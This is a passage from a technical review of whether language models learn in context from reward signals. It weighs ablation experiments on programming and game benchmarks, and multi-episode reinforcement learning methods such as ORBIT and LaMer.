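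Moving the best attempt to the end of the history had a much larger effect, raising the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Kwon's group concludes that position matters more than reward. But the rate for the worst attempt rose only from 2.5% to 3.2% when it came last, and a model that copies the most recent attempt should have copied both. The worst attempt is not harder to reproduce, since without rewards the model repeated it more often than the best one.

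One explanation is that the model uses the reward mainly for the attempt it has just read. Another is that it recognises a good program without needing the reward. Putting each attempt last with its reward reversed would distinguish these explanations, but the group does not report this test. (The appendix's discussion attributes the large position effect to the worst attempt, but both of the paper's tables attribute it to the best.)

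The order of past attempts in the prompt may also distort an ordinary improvement curve. Kwon's programming prompts held at most ten past attempts, drawn at random. But a system that lists attempts from lowest to highest reward could do better simply because the model copies the last one. The program would then have used the rewards to order the history, much as the filter in the classification experiments used them to select it.

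### Broken attempts work about as well

If a model learns from reward, its later attempts should be better than its early ones, and a history taken from the end of a run should be more useful than a set of independent attempts. Kwon's group compared prompts containing ten attempts from the end of a run with prompts containing ten independent attempts.

| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP, average score | ScienceWorld, average score |
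| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent attempts at the task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from the end of a full run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, with their middle parts shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, with pieces of attempts spliced together | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a random token inserted | 0.242 | Not tested |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random code or random valid actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

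On MBPP, the history from a full run did no better than independent attempts, and in ScienceWorld it did worse. This weakens the case that the rising curve shows accumulated learning. If ten independent attempts help as much as the end of a long run, the curve could rise because the prompt fills up with attempts, whatever their quality. In that case, the curve should level off once the prompt holds ten attempts, and any later rise would need another explanation. However, the comparison includes no score without a history, so it doesn't show how much any of these histories helped.

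The shuffled and spliced programs are more surprising, because most of the spliced ones would not run. The group's conclusion that the surface form of an attempt matters more than its correctness goes a little too far. A program with one stray token still contains nearly all of its method, and a reader who knows the language can see what it was meant to do. Shuffled lines still contain the right function names and formulas. The test does show that an attempt can be useful even if it doesn't work, which would also explain why the score beside it matters so little.

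The ScienceWorld scores are negative because the game can deduct 100 points for a disastrous or invalid action. If −100 is the lowest possible score, an average of −42.2 means that at least 42% of episodes ended below zero. These averages therefore depend more on how often the model avoids the deduction than on how much of the task it completes. Attempts at a different task worked as well as the model's own history on ScienceWorld, but halved the score on MBPP. The group attributes the difference to the actions and situations that ScienceWorld tasks share.

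### Why the rewards mattered more in classification

Removing or reversing the feedback eliminated most of the classification model's improvement but almost none of the improvement in Kwon's experiments. An obvious explanation is that the two kinds of task differ in what the model already knows. A programming problem states what the program must do, and a capable model can judge its own drafts. In the classification task, the model can't tell from the text and its guess which of 77 categories the bank uses for a question, so only the feedback can confirm a guess.

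This explanation can be tested against the other experiments with repeated attempts.

| Experiment | Does the model need the feedback to find the answer? | What uses the rewards to choose among attempts? | Effect of altering the rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification, successes only | Largely | A program | Most of the gain disappeared |
| Classification, all guesses kept | Largely | The model | Hardly any gain to lose |
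| Kwon's programming problems | Only partly | The model | Little change |
| Song's Game of 24 | No, it can check the arithmetic | The model | Performance fell with zeros |
| Song's unseen abstracts | Yes | The model | Not tested |

The first two rows concern the same task and the same missing information, but only the filtered history produced a large gain, so the need for feedback cannot fully explain the results. It also matters whether a program or the model has to apply the rewards. A model that merely copies its history will copy correct answers if the history has been filtered, but otherwise it will copy wrong answers too, and changing the rewards shown beside them has little effect.

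Reward can affect the curve through the choice of attempts, even if the model largely ignores the reward numbers. Kwon's group has some evidence for this from its own tasks. The model did better when a program put only the highest-scoring attempts in the prompt than when it put in only the lowest-scoring ones. The advantage of the highest-scoring attempts over a random selection was within the variation between runs.

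The Game of 24 fits this account less well. The model could check its own work there and no program selected attempts, but performance still fell when Song and colleagues set the rewards to zero. A zero marks a good step as a failure, while Kwon's main test removed the reward altogether. In the replay test, zeros and missing rewards had nearly the same effect on the best attempt (1.7% and 1.8%), but zeros reduced copying overall from 34.3% to 27.3%. The model can also tell from Game of 24 rewards which step went wrong, whereas a program's pass rate shows only that something did.

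ScienceWorld is the only benchmark both groups used. Song's group reports a general drop there when rewards are absent. It used a larger commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini, and plotted the best score so far, which hides the game's penalties. Kwon's group used Qwen3.5-9B and plotted the current score. Running both models with both kinds of ablation and the same scoring would show which of these differences matters.

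The unseen abstracts fit the explanation better. Song's curve kept rising on this task with every failure still in the prompt. If the rewards caused the rise, a strong enough model can use raw rewards when it has no other source of information. However, Song's group did not alter the scores to test whether the rewards were the cause.

Programming problems could provide the same test with a small change. Suppose a problem asks for a function that sorts a list of names, but the hidden tests require reverse alphabetical order, which the problem doesn't mention. The model can then tell a right program from a wrong one only by its pass rate. If the curve rises with true rewards and stays flat with random ones, the model is learning from reward. If it stays flat with both, the model cannot use the rewards even when it needs them. On the ordinary problems, close curves could mean either that the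 model cannot use the rewards or that it doesn't need them.

### Words instead of numbers, and time to think

How the prompt presents the rewards also affects the result. In one ScienceWorld run, the group replaced each number with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" or "success". With true rewards, the model did about as well as before. Reversing the phrases lowered its performance, whereas reversing the numbers had made no visible difference. A reward ablation that uses only numbers can therefore underestimate how much a model would use the same information in words.

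Reasoning may matter even more. In ScienceWorld, the prompt told Qwen to imitate high-scoring episodes, but Qwen could reply with only one action and no explanation, within 32 tokens. For the replay test, the group also tried having the model write a short thought after reading the history and before writing its program. It then repeated the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. This was the clearest preference for a better attempt in any condition that didn't change the order or number of attempts. The group does not report the same test without rewards, so the model may have identified the better program by thinking about the code rather than by using the rewards.

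Copying also fell when the prompt included a written summary of what had gone wrong alongside the ten attempts. The model then repeated one of the attempts about 18% of the time, close to the 16.3% without any history. An instruction to try something different had hardly any effect on copying.

Kwon's group limits its claim to raw histories and standard prompts, and excludes models trained specifically to improve in context. It tested no model known to have more than 100 billion parameters. A further ScienceWorld experiment with Llama-3.1-8B extended the finding to a second family of small models, with results for true, reversed and random rewards all within the variation between runs. GPT-5 mini and the other commercial models took part only in the fixed-history test, where ties make the counts hard to interpret, so the close curves all come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

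## Training a language model over several episodes

Algorithm distillation uses imitation to train small networks to improve in context, but reinforcement learning can teach the same skill to an ordinary language model. Lin and colleagues did this with a method called ORBIT, which rewards a model for its total successes over three episodes of the same game. They then froze the weights and tested the model on games it had not trained on.

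### Why the objective rewards early exploration

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single episodes starts the model with no history, and the reward depends only on that episode. ORBIT keeps the earlier episodes in context and gives one reward for the whole run,

R = I₁ + I₂ + I₃

where I₁ is 1 if the model succeeds in the first episode and 0 if it fails, and so on. An invented maze shows the difference. A model can take the most promising route every time, or it can use the first episode to look around.

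| Strategy | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Expected successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most promising route every time | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Look around first | 10% | 60% | 60% | 1.3 |

Single-episode training sees only the first column and favours the first strategy. ORBIT favours the second.

The model plays each game four times, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each run's reward with the average of the four. If the runs have 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, the average is 1, so the last run is one above it. GRPO then makes every move in that run more likely, including the moves in a failed first episode. Useless moves in the run get the same credit, but over many runs, moves that reveal something useful should get more credit in total.

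*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that makes this trade-off adjustable by multiplying the value of a success by a factor γ for each episode of delay. If we applied this factor to the maze example, looking around first would be worthwhile only if γ were above about 0.46. In the paper's experiments, a γ of 0.6 worked best in two games and 0.9 worked best in Minesweeper, where a player learns about hidden mines from the squares it opens.

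Neither objective directly rewards improvement from one episode to the next. A model that wins all three episodes gets the full reward without improving, so a higher total reward after training could simply mean that the model has become better at games.

### Five games for training and two for testing

| Game | Use | What stays the same between episodes | Moves per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
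| Rock-paper-scissors | Training | How often the opponent plays each move | 5 |
| Minesweeper | Training | The positions of the mines | 8 |
| Hangman | Training | The hidden word | 10 |
| Wordle | Training | The hidden word | 10 |
| Blackjack, simplified | Training | The deck | 4 |
| Maze | Test | The map | 9 |
| Mastermind | Test | The hidden code | 3 |

All three episodes have to fit in the model's 32,768-token context window. In Wordle, they can take up to 30 guesses in total, which leaves about 1,100 tokens per guess, including the reasoning. During training, a run that overflowed the window received no reward.

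Both test games are hard to win early on, but the model can learn from its failures. In Maze, it sees only the four neighbouring cells. In Mastermind, it has to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6, and after each guess it learns how many digits are right and how many are in the right place. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible codes, and the first guess leaves about 23 on average. The three guesses in one episode are often too few, but nine guesses over three episodes are ample for a careful player.

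The main comparison used Qwen3-8B and 256 versions of each test game. These are the success rates in the third episode:

| Game | Untrained for these games | Single-episode training | ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Each figure comes from 256 games, so ORBIT's ten-point lead over single-episode training in Maze is a little more than two standard errors. Its 38-point lead in Mastermind is much too large to be due to chance. Single-episode training scored six points below the original model, which could be due to chance.

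### What the single-episode baseline controls for

The single-episode model started from the same Qwen3-8B as ORBIT and trained on the same five games, so it could pick up the same general skills, such as answering in the right format and reasoning about hidden information. Its performance soon levelled off or fell, while ORBIT's rose from each episode to the next in both games. If these general skills explained ORBIT's results, the single-episode model should have improved in the same way.

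The change in score between episodes is better evidence of whether a model learns in context than its final score. In Maze, ORBIT finished 33 points above the original model, but single-episode training alone produced 23 of those points. Someone who saw only the third episode might attribute all 33 points to learning in context. A model that scores 50% in every episode and one that rises from 30% to 50% finish with the same score, but only the second shows any sign of having learned from its earlier attempts.

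Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentGym* that slopes can mislead too. A model with a high first score has little room to improve, while a small absolute gain can be a large percentage gain for a model with a low first score. They trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of ten related tasks instead of repeated attempts at one. In their number-guessing game, for example, the answer can supposedly be anything from 1 to 1,000 but always comes from the same small set. They trained a control on one task at a time. The first-task scores below are approximate because I calculated them from the published final scores and percentage gains.

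| Game | Trained on sequences, first to tenth task | Trained on single tasks, first to tenth task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number guessing | 0.36 to 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.31 |
| Secretary (accept or reject candidates) | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Mastermind | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.51 |
| Wordle | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0.62 to 0.24 |

Number guessing is the clearest case, because the two models started with almost the same score and then diverged. Each score is an average over 150 runs, with a standard error of up to four points, so the small rises in Mastermind and Wordle may be due to chance.

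The Wordle result shows a weakness in this kind of control. The model trained on single tasks began well, but its performance collapsed as its history grew. It wasn't trained on long histories, so the length alone may have lowered its scores, much as padding lowers the scores of other models. The same could be true of Lin and colleagues' baseline. ORBIT's slope may therefore be steeper partly because it learned to use earlier episodes and partly because it learned to perform well despite a long history.

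A better control would train the model with earlier episodes in context but reward each episode only for its own result. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison, using Qwen3-4B and three-episode runs. The model trained this way still improved over episodes but finished lower than the one trained with the paper's main method, which rewards each episode for its gain over the one before. Training with earlier episodes in context thus seems to account for some of the improvement, and assigning credit across episodes for more of it.

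### Exploring more, or using the results better?

Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states the 8B models reached after failing.

| Model | New states in episode 2 after one failure | New states in episode 3 after two failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained for these games | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Single-episode training | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 4.69 | 1.48 |

ORBIT explored most, but single-episode training produced about four-fifths of the increase in exploration in episode 2. The comparison is also uneven, because a better model fails mainly on harder games. Exploring an extra half a state is a weak explanation for ORBIT's higher success rate, which may be due more to ORBIT making better use of what it finds.

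Mittal's group separated the effect of producing a more useful history from the effect of using it better. In number guessing, they had one model play the first few tasks and another continue from the same history. With the second model fixed, histories from the sequence-trained model raised its later reward by 0.7% to 17.4%. With the history fixed, the sequence-trained model earned 13% to 30% more than the other model. This 13% to 30% gain includes any difference in ordinary skill, but the two models scored nearly the same on the first task, so most of it probably comes from better use of the history.

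Lin and colleagues attribute the model's habit of reviewing its failures to the training objective alone. But they also tell the model in the prompt that the task stays the same and that it should use information from earlier episodes. The model may have learned to follow that instruction well by training on the objective. Running ORBIT without the instruction would show whether the habit depends on it.

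### Larger models and a weaker first attempt

Among models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, increasing size raised scores most in the third episode. Scores in the first episode rose only slightly, and the 14B model could even do worse there. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models spend more of the first episode gathering information. This fits the objective, under which losing 20 points in the first episode is worthwhile if the next two together gain more than 20.

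The choice of model version could produce the same pattern. For this comparison, the group picked the version with the best third-episode success from the first 100 training steps, apparently measured on the test games themselves. This favours versions that do poorly in early episodes and well in later ones, and it somewhat inflates the final scores. A simple test would be to tell the model that it has only one episode. If its first score then rose, the model had been giving up early success in order to explore.

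LaMer showed a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B. In Minesweeper, it won 44.1% of games on the first attempt, while the best single-episode method won 52.0%. Within three attempts, LaMer won 74.4% and the single-episode method won 55.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt, so learning to explore does not require a weak start.

ORBIT with the 14B model also matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on average success across Maze and Mastermind. GPT-5.2 ran with high reasoning effort but without training by the group. The result shows how much targeted training can improve a small model on this kind of game. The comparison probably used the version selected for its third-episode score, which would slightly overstate ORBIT's performance.

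### Beyond three episodes

Three episodes are too few to show whether improvement will continue, but several related experiments ran for longer.

Yang and colleagues trained on three episodes and tested on up to ten. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the share of tasks solved at least once so far rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth episode. If all tasks were equally hard, five independent attempts with a 66.4% chance of success each would solve 1 − 0.336⁵ = 99.6% of them, so the curve is weak evidence of learning after episode 3.

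LaMer's three-attempt figures have the same problem. Its attempts were more varied than those of the single-episode models, which would help even if it ignored its history. In the main Minesweeper comparison, the single-episode method had no access to its earlier attempts. Adding them, along with written reflections on what had gone wrong, raised its score from 55.1% to 60.4%, still well short of LaMer's 74.4%. Running the LaMer model three times without its history would show how much of the remaining gap comes from variety. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer did better (80.5%) when it trained and played with reflections alone, so here too a shorter record helped.

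*Connect the Dots* (2026) avoids the running maximum by reporting the reward at each position in a sequence of tasks. During training, its models earned more reward at later positions in the sequence. The authors describe similar results on harder tasks in sequences of eight, which are longer than the training sequences. They call the results preliminary. In bandit problems, the models trained in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) kept their regret low over horizons six times longer than in training, but they tended to exploit too early. A good average reward can hide this problem, as in the GPT-4 tests.

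Rentschler and Roberts (2025) report the longest curve in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. On 50 new maps, the success rate rose from about 10% to 90% over about 30 episodes. Training had included 20 to 40 episodes per map, so the test runs were no longer than those in training.

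Much of that rise has another possible cause. At the start of each test, a program chose all the moves at random, then gradually handed control to the model over the first 20 episodes. Success would rise as the random moves disappeared, even if the model learned nothing after the first few episodes. There is more convincing evidence from a test in which the researchers changed the map after episode 30 without telling the model. Success dropped, then recovered almost to its previous level. By their description, the random moves had ended by then, so the model itself must have adapted to the new map.

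The random moves were added because the model explored poorly without them, often walking the same loop until time ran out. Its training had rewarded only what happened within an episode, so it got no reward for exploring to help in the next one. Rentschler and Roberts proposed fixing this by counting rewards from future episodes, as ORBIT does.

ORBIT's improvement was tested on only two other games, so how far it carries over is uncertain. Mittal's group trained a model on three games and tested it on a fourth, repeating this so that each of the four games was the test game once. The trained model always had a higher total score than the original, by 14% on average. But in number guessing its score still fell over the ten tasks, and in Hangman it improved less over the tasks than the original model, which had started much lower.

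### Learning from reward or from what the game reveals

ORBIT's main experiments include no reward ablation, and one might not reveal much in these two games. A failed maze run shows where the walls are, and each Mastermind guess narrows down the code, so a model could learn from its own actions without ever seeing a reward. Replacing the earlier episodes with episodes from a different maze would at least test whether the model needs history from the same maze.

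Frozen Lake is better suited to a reward ablation. The model sees only the number of the tile it is on, and an episode ends whether the model reaches the goal or falls into a hole, so it can tell the two outcomes apart only by the reward. If the rewards are reversed, a model that learns from them should start heading for the holes.
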